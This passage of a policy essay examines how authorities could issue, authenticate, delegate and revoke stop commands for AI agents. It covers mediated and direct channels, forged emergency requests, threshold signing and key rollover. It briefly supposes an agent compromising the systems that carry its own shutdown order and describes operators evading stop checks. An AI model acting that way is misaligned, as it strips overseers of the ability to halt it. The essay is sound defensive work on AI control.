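The argument is weakest for what Perez calls a "sequenced shutdown". An escalator can halt at once with little risk, but operators must shut down a chemical plant in a set order. The plant holds hot, pressurized and reactive materials, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic release that the stop was meant to prevent. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant after it accidentally triggered a shutdown. The controllers had entered their safe state and halted the process automatically, so this false stop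 followed a procedure that engineers had prepared. A forged command that bypassed that procedure could have done far more harm.

A rocket is the extreme case, because a forged destruct command does irreversible damage. Extra protection against forged commands is justified there, even though people could die if the rocket misses a genuine one.

AI agents fall all along this range. An e-mail sorter can halt at once, but an agent that halts while moving customer records between databases may leave both incomplete. Perez notes that a halted system also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, which somebody has to close one by one. If agent 4417, the dispatch agent in the earlier example, stopped without warning, its delivery robots might stand in the road waiting for directions.

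The damage from a false stop therefore depends largely on what the command does. An order to wipe the agent's memory or destroy its records is much closer to the rocket's destruct command than a pause is, so an executor should require much stronger proof before obeying it.

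## Should an authority's command go straight to the agent or through the company that runs it?

A person or a program has to apply the rule that a more destructive order needs stronger proof. In a mediated design, the authority sends its order to the company that runs the agent, whose staff check the order and stop the agent. In a direct design, the authority holds a private key, and the agent's software or its host computer obeys any command signed with that key, without involving the company's staff. To pause agent 4417, for example, the transport regulator would send its order to a duty manager in a mediated design or to a program in a direct one.

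The Polish railway radio-stop is a direct channel, though it uses no cryptographic key to authenticate commands. Most legal powers over AI systems work through companies, as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic did.

### Forged orders from real police accounts

Technology companies already receive urgent requests from officials they have never met, and criminals have learned to imitate those officials. When police believe someone's life is in danger, they can send a company an emergency data request for a customer's details. US law lets the company answer without a court order if it believes in good faith that the emergency is real. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies dated 4 November, warned that criminals were probably using hacked government email accounts to send such requests.

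Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, had already described the trick in March 2022, and Bloomberg reported that month that Apple and Meta had given customers' data to impostors the year before. By 2024, criminals were selling the means to do it. One seller claimed to control government accounts from more than 25 countries, and another offered coaching and genuine subpoenas that had been stolen. These claims come from advertisements, so the real supply may have been smaller, but Krebs on Security (2024) also reported that the FBI had urged police forces worldwide to secure their e-mail.

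These forgeries are hard to catch because they come from real government accounts. Checking the address confirms which account sent the request, but not who was using it. A digital signature would fail in the same way if a thief had the official's key. According to the FBI, forgers in December 2023 were also pressuring companies by claiming that somebody would suffer greatly or die unless the data arrived immediately. Someone forging a stop command could apply the same pressure, because nearly every emergency stop comes with a claim that delay is dangerous.

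PayPal refused one forged request, which cited an investigation into child trafficking and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the laws cited belong to the country the request supposedly comes from. A careful forger can get those details right. The bureau also suggests contacting the sender and the originating authority. Contacting the sender is little use, because an intruder who controls the sender's account will confirm the request, so the company needs to call the agency on a number it already had. Some companies have moved requests from e-mail to online portals, such as the one run by Kodex, where an agency must register before its officers can make requests.

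A company that doubts a stop command is genuine could pause the agent first and call the agency afterwards, provided the pause itself does little harm, because it can usually lift a pause. It doesn't have this option with a doubtful data request, since it cannot take back a customer's address after sending it to a criminal.

### A national centre that checks the request

The United States has a procedure for shutting down mobile phone networks under which the companies don't have to identify officials themselves. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities in New York cut mobile service in several road tunnels with little coordination, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. In March 2006, the government approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) to coordinate such shutdowns and the restoration of service.

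Under SOP 303, a state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's designee or the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security decides that a network should be shut down in an area as small as a tunnel or as large as a metropolitan area. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, which authenticates it, asks questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers. The carriers then switch off their own equipment. Restoring service follows a similar route.

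A carrier therefore has to recognize only one centre rather than the officials of every state, much as an aircraft receiver under ICAO's bridge model would deal with one intermediary. The centre can also become good at spotting impostors, whereas a carrier that gets such a request once in a decade never will. But if an impostor fools the centre, every carrier will probably obey the false request, and if the centre is unreachable, a genuine request won't get through to any carrier.

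Most of the procedure is secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, sued to obtain it, and the department replied that publication would let impostors copy the verification methods and pose as the designated officials. A federal appeals court largely sided with the department in 2015. The department may well have been right about the danger, but the need to keep the method secret is a weakness. A check that uses digital signatures stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the private key remains secret.

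The centre's questions also do not address the legal objection. Kevin Bankston (2012), a civil-liberties lawyer, argued that cutting off a network silences the lawful speech of everyone on it, possibly millions of people, and that the procedure fails the strict test the US Constitution sets for such restraints. He objected in particular that the Department of Homeland Security gives the approval rather than a court.

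An authority that controls the equipment can cut service without going through a company. In August 2011 BART, the San Francisco area's rail operator, cut phone service in several of its stations to disrupt a planned protest. It controlled the underground equipment, so no outside company had to agree. Authentication would not have prevented the shutdown, because BART was a genuine authority. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into such shutdowns the following year, and California later required its officials to get a court order before cutting service or, in an emergency, to apply for one within hours.

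### Orders to driverless fleets

California's rules for driverless cars are the closest working precedent for stopping AI agents through the companies that run them. A state law, AB 1777, lets emergency officials send a company an "emergency geofencing message" to have its cars leave or avoid an area. This is only a partial stop, since the cars keep running but can't drive in that area.

The law has applied since 1 July 2026. Its text, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives the company two minutes after receiving a message to instruct its fleet. The message must state how long the restriction will last, and an official may extend it. The company must also have a dedicated emergency line, answered within 30 seconds by a person who can immobilize a car or have it move as an official directs. If a car has an onboard override system, the company must give police and firefighters access to it so they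 can stop the car manually. The override is a direct stop, and its security depends on the user having to be at the car.

The law defines broadly who may send a message. "Emergency response official" includes dispatchers, police officers and first responders, but the list is not exhaustive. A message may use any common means of communication and may identify the place by street address, junction or coordinates. The section does not require the sender to be verified. The closest it comes is a registration step, in which an official gives notice of wanting to use the system and the company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. A sensible company could use that time to set up an account or a callback number for each agency, but the law does not require this.

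A company that doubts a message has little time to investigate. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' April 2026 announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, warns that a company whose cars violate a restriction may lose part or all of its permit, "depending on the circumstances". The department could therefore forgive a company that hesitated over a suspicious message, but relying on that would be risky. Obeying is also usually safer because a false geofence around one street mostly causes detours.

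The California DMV originally wanted restrictions to last until the agency that requested them cleared them. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), objected, also on behalf of the city's police and firefighters, because clearing every message would take up dispatchers' time and the law already made restrictions lapse automatically. The DMV agreed, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it rewrote the definition to follow the law. The change also limits the damage from forgery, because a false message now expires even if nobody notices it.

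### What happened when officials called

The reason for the 30-second rule became clear before it took effect, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, the city's main operator, stopped in the streets because the traffic lights were dark. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself.

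SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, recorded a 40-minute ambulance delay and two fires where cars blocked firefighters, including the substation fire. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, while the Assembly counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars was probably lower.

The channel through the company failed because the emergency that made officials call had also overwhelmed the people answering, not because anyone doubted that the dispatchers were genuine. SFMTA had raised this risk six months earlier, pointing out that the draft rules required backup communications between the company and its cars but set no such standard for the link between officials and the company. It also noted that companies would not have to submit data showing whether they met the 30-second target.

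More than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in a parking area during San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026), an unsigned article from Live in the Future, reports that nobody sent a geofencing message in the law's first three weeks, including that night. The article is a weak source, and agencies may have used the power since. The law only requires the company to give the instruction within two minutes, but the article treats that limit as a deadline for clearing the area. It is right that no order would have freed cars that were hemmed in by traffic, some with flat batteries.

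In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles used a slower power and banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after several incidents, according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had been using freeways in five areas, three of them outside California (Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A company can therefore extend a stop beyond the issuer's jurisdiction, which a key that worked only on cars in California could not have done.

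Until April 2026, the department's rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit, so when it wanted the operator Cruise to run fewer cars in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut. The new rules let it restrict a fleet's size, hours, roads or area, and a company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on what it has fixed. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that a new California rule also penalizes companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

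Austin relies on cooperation with companies. Its police told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that they had worked with companies to arrange geofences around hospitals, fire stations, schools and special events. Because these are agreed in advance, nobody has to authenticate an urgent message. A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would extend California's hotline and two-minute rule to the whole country, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), a summary by a San Francisco advocacy group. Waymo said it supported efforts to standardize how companies deal with first responders, but KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) notes that the bill includes no money for training first responders.

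A national system would multiply the number of people a company has to recognize. RapidSOS, which connects devices to emergency services, already markets a "secure kill switch" for vehicle fleets that authorized personnel can trigger, along with a link to more than 23,500 public agencies. Suppose each of those agencies could send stop commands, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of losing control of an account in a given year. The chance that at least one would lose control is:

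*1 − (1 − 0.0001)^23,500 ≈ 90%*

The one-in-10,000 figure is invented. Criminals buy and sell police accounts, so the true risk may be higher. A company's staff might catch a forged command sent from one of these accounts, but if agents automatically obeyed any registered agency, one careless police department would be enough to allow a false stop.

### The off switch in the electricity meter

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, security researchers at Cambridge, analyzed the dangers of a direct design in *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010). Britain was planning to replace some 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart meters. Energy companies wanted to disconnect the supply remotely, mainly to move customers who had not paid their bills onto prepayment without sending anyone to the house. Remote disconnection could also help ration electricity during shortages.

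Anderson and Fuloria argued that the switches in smart meters would create a strategic weakness. Until then, an attacker who wanted to black out a country had to damage power stations or the grid, which were increasingly well defended. With smart meters, an attacker who captured the control centre or its keys could disconnect homes remotely. A faulty software update might have the same effect. Each switch was a modest convenience for a supplier, but controlling millions of them with the same few keys made them dangerous.

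They suggested four kinds of remedy. Stop channels for AI agents could use all of them, though each has a cost:

- **Shared control** requires more than one party to approve a command, as with nuclear weapons. It makes both theft and insider abuse harder, but one absent key-holder can delay a genuine stop.
- **Backup keys** let the rightful owner regain control of devices after somebody steals the main key. The owner then has a second set of keys to protect.
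- **Rate limits** cap how many devices can switch off in a given time. At 1,000 disconnections an hour, an attacker would need more than five years to reach 47 million meters. The same cap would have stretched a halt of the 1,200 or so agents in the OpenAI incident to over an hour.
- **Local override** lets the person on the spot restore the supply. A householder has every reason to use it honestly, but an operator whose agent is making money from fraud would use it to undo a genuine stop.

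Rate limits have to be applied centrally, since a single meter cannot detect how many others have just received the same command. Britain eventually put a central company between suppliers and smart meters, and that company can hold back an unusually large batch of commands. The suppliers' commands are still direct, but an intermediary checks them for signs of an attack. An AI regulator could send its commands through a similar relay, which would not need the power to create commands of its own.

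### Is a power to stop like a power to read?

Governments have often asked for a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages, and security specialists have usually opposed it. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen specialists including Anderson and Schneier, argues against it. Secure systems increasingly delete each key after use so that a later theft exposes little, and guaranteed access would require keeping those keys. It would also make systems more complex, which would introduce new flaws. Whoever held the access keys would become a prime target for attackers. If one government got access, others would demand it too, including governments that persecute their critics.

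The first objection hardly applies to a stop. An agent that checks a regulator's signature stores only a public key, so the designers don't have to weaken any other encryption. A thief who steals the private key can forge new stops but cannot use it to read old conversations. Victims would also notice a false stop, usually within minutes, so the authority could revoke the stolen key after its first use. By contrast, someone can read a person's messages for years without leaving a trace. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the interception functions in a Greek mobile network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, and nobody found out for months.

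However, a stolen stop key could do serious damage the first time it is used, because it can halt every agent that trusts it at once. A thief with a reading key still has to find something worth reading. If hospitals or power companies depend on the halted agents, the damage is done before the revocation reaches them. The risk of being noticed also deters a saboteur less than a spy, because a saboteur wants people to notice. A stop key is therefore safer than a reading key if it reaches few agents and each stop is easy to undo, but it could be much more dangerous if it reaches every agent at once.

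The other objections still mostly apply. Any code that can halt an agent from outside adds room for bugs, in a part of the system that operators will rarely use. An agent that serves customers in 50 countries could face 50 governments that each want a key. The Chinese or American authorities might have a fair claim to stop an agent operating on their territory, but a company could hardly give every government a key to the whole fleet. It would have to divide its agents by country, and the June directive showed that this can go badly when a company cannot sort its users by nationality.

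Criminals can avoid government access by choosing encryption software that doesn't provide it, and a malicious operator can likewise avoid stop commands by running an open-weight model in a program that ignores them. A direct key built into commercial agents would therefore work best on the companies most likely to obey an ordinary order.

### Where each design is weak

| Problem | Order through the company | Command straight to the agent or its host |
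|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes at best, and much longer if staff are overwhelmed | Seconds after the official decides |
| Impersonation | A convincing message may fool staff, though they may also notice something odd | A forger without the key gets nowhere |
| Stolen key or account | The thief still has to get past a person | The thief can halt every agent that trusts the key |
| Insider abuse | Someone at the company can stop or shield an agent | Someone at the authority can stop any agent within reach |
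| Misuse by a genuine official | The company can object before it acts, though the law may require it to obey first | The agent has stopped before anyone can object |
| Refusal | The company may simply not act | The command works only if the company cannot remove the check |

The mediated design works best when the company is honest and its agent does complicated work. The company's staff know that 4417 has 30 robots in the street and can bring them to the kerb before pausing the agent. They can tell the regulator that it has named the wrong agent. They can also recognize an absurd order, such as one to halt every delivery in the country because of a collision at one junction, even if its signature is valid. A program could apply limits set in advance, but it would have trouble with an order that is lawful on its face but plainly mistaken.

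The strongest argument for sending commands directly to the agent is that the company may be unable to relay them. A small operator may have no staff on duty if an agent starts emptying bank accounts at night, and a company may go bankrupt. Colgan and colleagues raise the possibility that the agent has compromised the computers that would carry a shutdown order. A key held by the authority and checked by hardware that the agent cannot alter would still work in all these cases.

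An operator's possible refusal is a weaker argument for a direct key than it looks, though it is usually the main one. A hostile operator can remove the check from its own software, so another company has to run it, such as the cloud company that rents out the machine or the provider that serves the model. The regulator could also send an order to that company's staff. Against a hostile operator, most of the benefit therefore comes from reaching a second company, and automating the stop only makes it faster.

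That suggests a mixture in which the regulator goes to the operator first. It would sign every command so that the operator's software could instantly check the sender and its permissions. The operator's staff would then have a short time, perhaps two minutes as in California, to pause agent 4417 safely or explain why they should not. If they did neither, the regulator would send the same signed command to the cloud company or model provider, which would cut off only that agent. Commands would take effect automatically only if they ordered a brief pause of an agent that can stop safely, and a person would always have to approve an order to delete an agent or its records.

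A second route helps with missed stops and makes false ones more likely. If either route can stop the agent, a forger needs to defeat only the easier one, while a genuine command fails only if both routes do. With *f₁* and *f₂* as the chances that a forgery succeeds on each route, and *m₁* and *m₂* as the chances that a genuine command fails on each, and assuming that the routes fail independently:

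*chance of a false stop = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)*

*chance of a missed stop = m₁ × m₂*

Suppose an agent stops when a command arrives by either route, and the two routes fail independently. If a forged command has a 1% chance of succeeding on one route and 2% on the other, a forger who tries both has about a 3% chance of stopping the agent. If genuine commands fail 10% of the time on one route and 20% on the other, sending them by both cuts missed stops to 2%. That is a good trade-off for most agents, but it may be a bad one for an agent that runs a chemical plant, where the regulator might want the command to arrive by both routes before anything stops.

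The routes are unlikely to fail independently, though. In San Francisco, one power cut stopped the cars, knocked out the traffic lights and jammed the company's phone lines. An operator and its cloud provider might share a network connection or a login service, or rely on the same AI model to screen incoming orders. A regulator that wants the second route to work when the first fails would have to test it with the first switched off.

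## How could a stopping authority's keys be issued, limited, shared and withdrawn?

A regulator that signs its stop commands needs a private key, and every executor needs the matching public key. The schemes proposed for AI agents are still early drafts, so the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS) is a better guide to managing such a key. DNS turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, the root key has anchored the digital signatures that let servers check those addresses. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates DNS, manages the root key through a set of functions called IANA.

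### What the certificate should permit

The transport regulator in the earlier example would start by obtaining a certificate. Whoever issues it effectively decides who can halt agents, so the certifier should be a body that sends no stop commands of its own, such as one that already certifies government departments' keys. It would check what powers the law gives the regulator and write them into the certificate, much as a fire engine's certificate states that it may ask for emergency preemption. At least four limits seem necessary:

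| Limit | In the example | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Agents that dispatch delivery robots | Somebody has to keep a register of which agents those are |
| Actions | Pause for up to six hours, but never delete records | Executors have to agree on what "pause" means |
| Territory | Deliveries within the country | One agent can serve several countries from one data centre |
| Duration | Valid for one day | The certifier has to renew it every day |

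The regulator may also want to give its inspectors their own keys. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each AI agent, tie it to a legally responsible person and check its dealings against contracts and laws as it acts. Under AULA, nobody can pass on more power than they hold. If stop commands followed this rule, the regulator could authorize a city inspector to pause agents in that city for an hour. An executor could check the inspector's certificate against the regulator's without contacting anyone.

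### Signatures, shared secrets or TESLA

The three methods of authentication described earlier differ in ways that matter for a stop command:

| | Shared secret (MAC) | Digital signature | TESLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the executor can check | At once | At once | After the issuer releases the key |
| Size | Often 128 or 256 bits | 512 bits for the kind Galileo uses | A short MAC, then a key (128 bits in Galileo) |
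| Need for a clock | Only to reject old commands | Only to reject old commands | Essential, because a slow clock lets forgeries through |
| What a thief gains by opening one executor | The power to command every executor with the same key | Nothing useful for forgery | Nothing useful for forgery |
| Later proof of who gave the command | None, because the executor could have made the code | Good | None by itself, because anyone can make the code once the key is out |

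A digital signature is the best choice for most agents. Its 512 bits are only about as much data as a line of text, which hardly matters to an agent with an internet connection, though the extra size would be a serious problem for an aircraft transponder. TESLA might suit a satellite broadcasting to remote machines over a channel with very little bandwidth.

TESLA's delay is tolerable if little can go wrong while the executor waits for the key. A 30-second wait is fine for a notice that a street will close to delivery robots tomorrow, but an agent emptying bank accounts at 20 payments a minute would make ten more in that time. The executor could pause the agent provisionally and let it resume if the key never arrives, but then anyone could repeatedly cause short pauses by sending forgeries. An attacker could also defeat a genuine command by blocking the later message that carries its key.

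### Keeping the key offline

A private key is safest on a machine that is never connected to a network, but a stopping authority may need to use its key at any hour. The managers of the root key handle a similar problem with two layers of keys.

The root key is stored in hardware security modules, devices that can destroy the key if they detect tampering. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), these devices are never online, and staff switch them on only under strict procedures. At a formal ceremony each quarter, the root key signs the working keys that will sign the DNS data in the following quarter.

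A stopping authority could likewise use a well-guarded main key to certify its duty officers' keys at scheduled ceremonies. The officers could then sign commands at any hour. Somebody who stole a duty key could do only what its certificate allowed, perhaps issue brief pauses in one region. The authority could replace the key without changing anything on the executors, since they would already trust the main key.

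Outsiders take part in the root ceremonies so that the public doesn't have to trust ICANN alone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven cryptographic officers at each of two sites, plus seven people who hold shares for recovering the key. They come from 17 countries, and nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or the companies that run the root may serve. A stopping authority could invite judges, civil-liberties groups and technical experts to its own ceremonies.

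### Splitting one key among five people

Each of the root's devices holds a complete copy of the key. Threshold signing can avoid this by giving each holder only a share, so a set number of holders must cooperate to sign. *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this, a protocol called FROST, short for Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold.

The shares are points on a curve. Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to use it. A trusted dealer picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and writes the formula *y = 7 + 4x + 2x²*. The holders receive the values of *y* for *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 13, 23, 37, 55 and 77. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the secret. The first three holders, for example, could calculate 3 × 13 − 3 × 23 + 37 = 7. Two points aren't enough, because for every possible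 secret there is a curve of this kind that passes through both. The real scheme does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

FROST's holders never perform that last calculation, because whoever did so would learn the whole key. They sign a stop command in two rounds instead:

1. Each of the three holders picks fresh random numbers and sends a coordinator a commitment to them, which fixes the numbers without revealing them.
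2. Each holder uses those numbers and their share of the key to compute part of a signature on the command. The coordinator combines the parts.

A FROST signature looks like one from a single person, and executors check it with one public key. Two versions of FROST produce signatures that existing software for the common Ed25519 and Ed448 methods can check. An authority already using either method could therefore divide its key among five people without changing any delivery robots.

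The coordinator learns no secrets but can refuse to do its job. A holder who sends a faulty part makes the attempt fail. The coordinator can identify that holder and start again with someone else, or use ROAST, a companion protocol designed to cope with such holders. Either way, the command may go out late. The dealer also briefly knows the whole key. Holders can avoid this by generating their shares jointly, but RFC 9591 does not specify how.

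Connolly and colleagues recommend that key holders check what they are signing. This is important for stop commands because three officials who approve whatever appears on their screens give little more protection than one. Each official should see the command's target, action and duration on a device that the coordinator doesn't control.

### How many holders should have to sign?

If each of *n* holders has probability *p* of losing control of their key, the chance that a thief gets at least *k* keys is:

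*P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding up every j from k to n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders from *n*. The same formula gives the chance that at least *k* holders answer in an emergency, with *p* as the probability of reaching each one. For five holders, assume a 1% chance that somebody steals any given key and a 90% chance of reaching any given holder in time:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can forge a stop | Chance that a genuine stop is available |
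|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 99.999% |
| Two of five | 0.1% | 99.95% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 99.1% |
| Four of five | 0.000005% | 91.9% |
| All five | 0.00000001% | 59% |

Requiring three of five signatures looks like a good balance. It makes forgery about 5,000 times less likely than accepting any one signature, and genuine stops fail less than 1% of the time. Requiring all five would block about 40% of genuine stops to reduce a forgery risk that is already tiny.

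These figures assume that the holders' misfortunes are independent, which is doubtful. The root's key-holders live on several continents, but the pandemic affected all of them at once, and ICANN had to hold its ceremonies with everyone attending remotely. According to ICANN slides published by NOG.fi, face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022, and ICANN abandoned a new root key made in 2023 because the hardware security modules were reaching the end of their life. Five holders of stop keys might all use the same model of device, and one flaw in it could expose every share.

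Even a small risk shared by all five keys can account for most of the chance of forgery. If there is one chance in 1,000 that a single flaw exposes all five, the chance of forgery under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%, roughly a hundredfold. Requiring all five signatures would still leave it at about 0.1%, because the flaw exposes every key. Shared failures can also block a legitimate stop. If 2% of emergencies cut off every holder, the three-of-five rule can deliver a stop only about 97% of the time. With five holders in place, giving them different devices and different ways to communicate is likely to do more good than adding a sixth.

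The table also leaves out disagreement. A holder who can be reached may refuse to sign because the order seems unlawful. Such a refusal is a useful check on abuse, but it can also block a needed stop. An authority might let one duty officer order a short pause, but require three signatures to extend it and more to delete anything.

### Introducing a new key

Executors that trust an old key can accept a new one that is signed with it. ICANN's latest change of the DNS root key worked this way. ICANN created the new key in April 2024 and added it to the DNS in January 2025, in a list signed with the old key. Servers that update automatically had to keep finding the new key there for at least 30 days before trusting it, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains. The wait gives the rightful owner time to notice if someone who stole the old key is trying to use it to add their own.

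The new key took over on 11 October 2026. IANA will mark the old one as revoked on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. IANA aims to change the key every three years and to publish each successor about two years in advance, which would let it switch early in an emergency. This timetable is ambitious, since the first two keys each lasted about eight years.

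According to ICANN, more than 95% of the servers that reported their status had adopted the new key before the change. The status of servers that don't report is unknown. The change went as planned, but JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) notes that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. One administrator said that older servers could no longer find signed domains and that e-mail had piled up, and a user found that their router had only the old key (Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*).

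A similar failure in a stop channel would be harder to notice. DNS servers use the root key constantly, so people find out within days if a server has missed a key change. An executor may go years without receiving a stop command. If 5% of executors missed a key change, they would ignore a genuine command, and nobody would know until an emergency. The authority would therefore have to send harmless test commands signed with the new key and follow up on every executor that did not confirm them.

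### Withdrawing a stolen key

When a stopping authority discovers that its key has been stolen, it has to make executors reject that key and accept another. A replacement that takes 30 days to gain trust would come too late, so the authority should give executors the public half of a spare key in advance and keep the private half in a different place, on different equipment. The certifier should also be able to revoke the stolen key, in case the thief has locked the authority out. A forged revocation would block genuine stops, so executors need to authenticate revocations as carefully as stop commands.

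Revocation is difficult when an executor is offline as the notice goes out. IANA plans to publish the old root key's revocation for 70 days, but a server that was switched off for the whole period would miss it. Galileo repeats its revocation notices to reach receivers that were offline when earlier ones were sent.

An expiry date ends trust in a credential even if news of its revocation never arrives. In AULA, a company that hasn't heard about a revoked credential will stop relying on it when it expires, so the credential can't be wrongly trusted for longer than its lifetime. If a stopping authority used 30-day certificates, a thief could use a stolen key for up to 30 days, or 15 days on average if theft is equally likely on any day. One-day certificates would reduce the average to 12 hours.

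If certificates last only a day, a delivery robot that has been offline for two days will hold an expired one. The authority can avoid this problem by attaching its current certificate to every stop command. The robot then needs only the certifier's long-lasting public key and a reasonably accurate clock to check the certificate. The authority has to obtain a new certificate each day, but this is much easier than getting one to every robot. If the certifier's systems fail for more than a day, however, the authority's certificate will expire and robots will reject every stop command. A certificate lasting several days might therefore be a better compromise.

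Ratify, a protocol for delegating permissions to AI agents, deliberately has no command to revoke all the certificates a person has issued, because one mistake could stop 10,000 customers' agents. Anyone who needs to revoke them all has to revoke each one individually. A stopping authority could similarly limit how many agents each stop command can name.

### A public record of every command

An authority can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft, and a log of commands would help it detect the theft. Each executor would report every command it received, and the authority would look for any it had not sent. The log would also help courts and journalists notice if a genuine official was using the power too often.

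ICANN publishes scripts, audit logs and photographs from its root ceremonies, as IANA's *DNSSEC Information* shows. This openness suits a key used on a schedule, but a public stop command could warn a criminal that investigators had found one of his agents and give him time to move the others. The authority could instead publish only a hash of the command at first, with a random number mixed in so that nobody could guess the contents. It could release the text later, and anyone could then check it against the hash.

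A log should record both what the authority ordered and what happened. AULA would record separately when an agent's authority was legally withdrawn and when the agent stopped, so that anyone with access could measure the delay. Singh (2026) proposes cryptographically sealed records that trace an agent's actions from instruction to execution, and the same approach might work for stops. If the authority uses FROST, it will also need a separate record of who signed, because the finished signature does not show which three of the five holders took part.

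Requiring executors to reject any command missing from the log would make it much harder to use a stolen key secretly, but it would also let an attacker block every stop by taking the log offline. A sensible rule would be for executors to obey a short pause first and check the log afterwards, but to check the log before carrying out an order that does permanent damage.

### When two states claim one agent

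Agent 4417 might run in an Irish data centre and dispatch robots in Finland and Estonia. Finland and Estonia could each claim authority over the robots on their streets, and Ireland could claim authority over the computers. If Finland orders a pause while Estonia wants medicine deliveries to continue, both governments can produce valid signatures, so checking the signatures won't determine which order the agent should follow.

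Territorial limits would resolve many of these disputes. Blycha and colleagues argue that a state can set the terms for any agent acting in its economy, no matter who owns the model or where it runs. If a Finnish certificate covered only deliveries in Finland, 4417 could stop delivering there and continue in Estonia. This works only if the company can separate the two operations, which Anthropic could not do with its users in June 2026.

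An order to the Irish data centre is harder to confine, because it would stop deliveries in both of the other countries. Governments could agree that the state where an agent causes harm has priority in ordering a stop, and that the state hosting the computers acts only at its request or in an extreme emergency. They would also need to agree on who may lift a pause. If any state could, an operator would look for the most lenient government. A pause that only its issuer could lift would need an expiry date and a right of appeal, to prevent a single state from keeping an agent out of service indefinitely.

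The EU's rules for unsafe AI systems partly solve this problem for its members, since the European Commission can decide whether one country's measure should apply in all of them. No equivalent body exists for a dispute between, say, China and the United States. States could still recognize each other's certificates through a bridge like the one ICAO is considering for aviation, but that would only establish which government had sent an order.

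### When the algorithm wears out

Replacing a key is fairly simple if the receiver already supports the new key's algorithm. Changing the algorithm is much harder, and long-lived receivers will probably have to do it at least once.

Signature schemes can fail suddenly. Rainbow, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had reached the third round of the US standards agency's competition for such signatures when Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022). His attack could work out the private key for Rainbow's smallest version from the public key in about a weekend on an ordinary laptop. The agency did not select Rainbow that July. A regulator whose delivery robots could check only signatures from the smallest version would have had to update or replace every robot.

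ICANN expects a planned change to take much longer. It has used the same family of algorithms, RSA, for the root key since 2010, and had no established way to change it. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) sets out a four-year move to ECDSA, a newer algorithm with shorter signatures:

1. In 2027, ICANN makes an ECDSA key and stores copies at both of its sites.
2. It adds ECDSA signatures to the root's data, and then publishes the new keys.
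3. For almost two years, it signs everything with both algorithms while servers learn to trust the new key.
4. It revokes the RSA key, removes it from the DNS, and destroys the copies at both sites by 2030.

At each ceremony, ICANN will also prepare the signatures it would need to delay the next step or go back to the previous one. It will not be able to go back once it has revoked the RSA key, because a revoked key must never return to use.

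Carrying two signatures makes DNS replies longer. To keep most replies within a safe size, ICANN will temporarily shorten the RSA working keys from 2,048 to 1,536 bits, which makes them somewhat weaker. ICANN received 12 comments, ranging from broad support to technical concerns (ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026)), and Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to carry out the plan unchanged. Like RSA, ECDSA doesn't resist quantum computers, so the root will eventually need another change.

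A stopping authority could also sign every command with both the old and new algorithms while it switches between them. Old executors would check the signature they support, and new ones could check both. An executor that accepts either signature is only as secure as the weaker algorithm, because a forger has to break just one. New executors should therefore require both once the authority reliably sends them.

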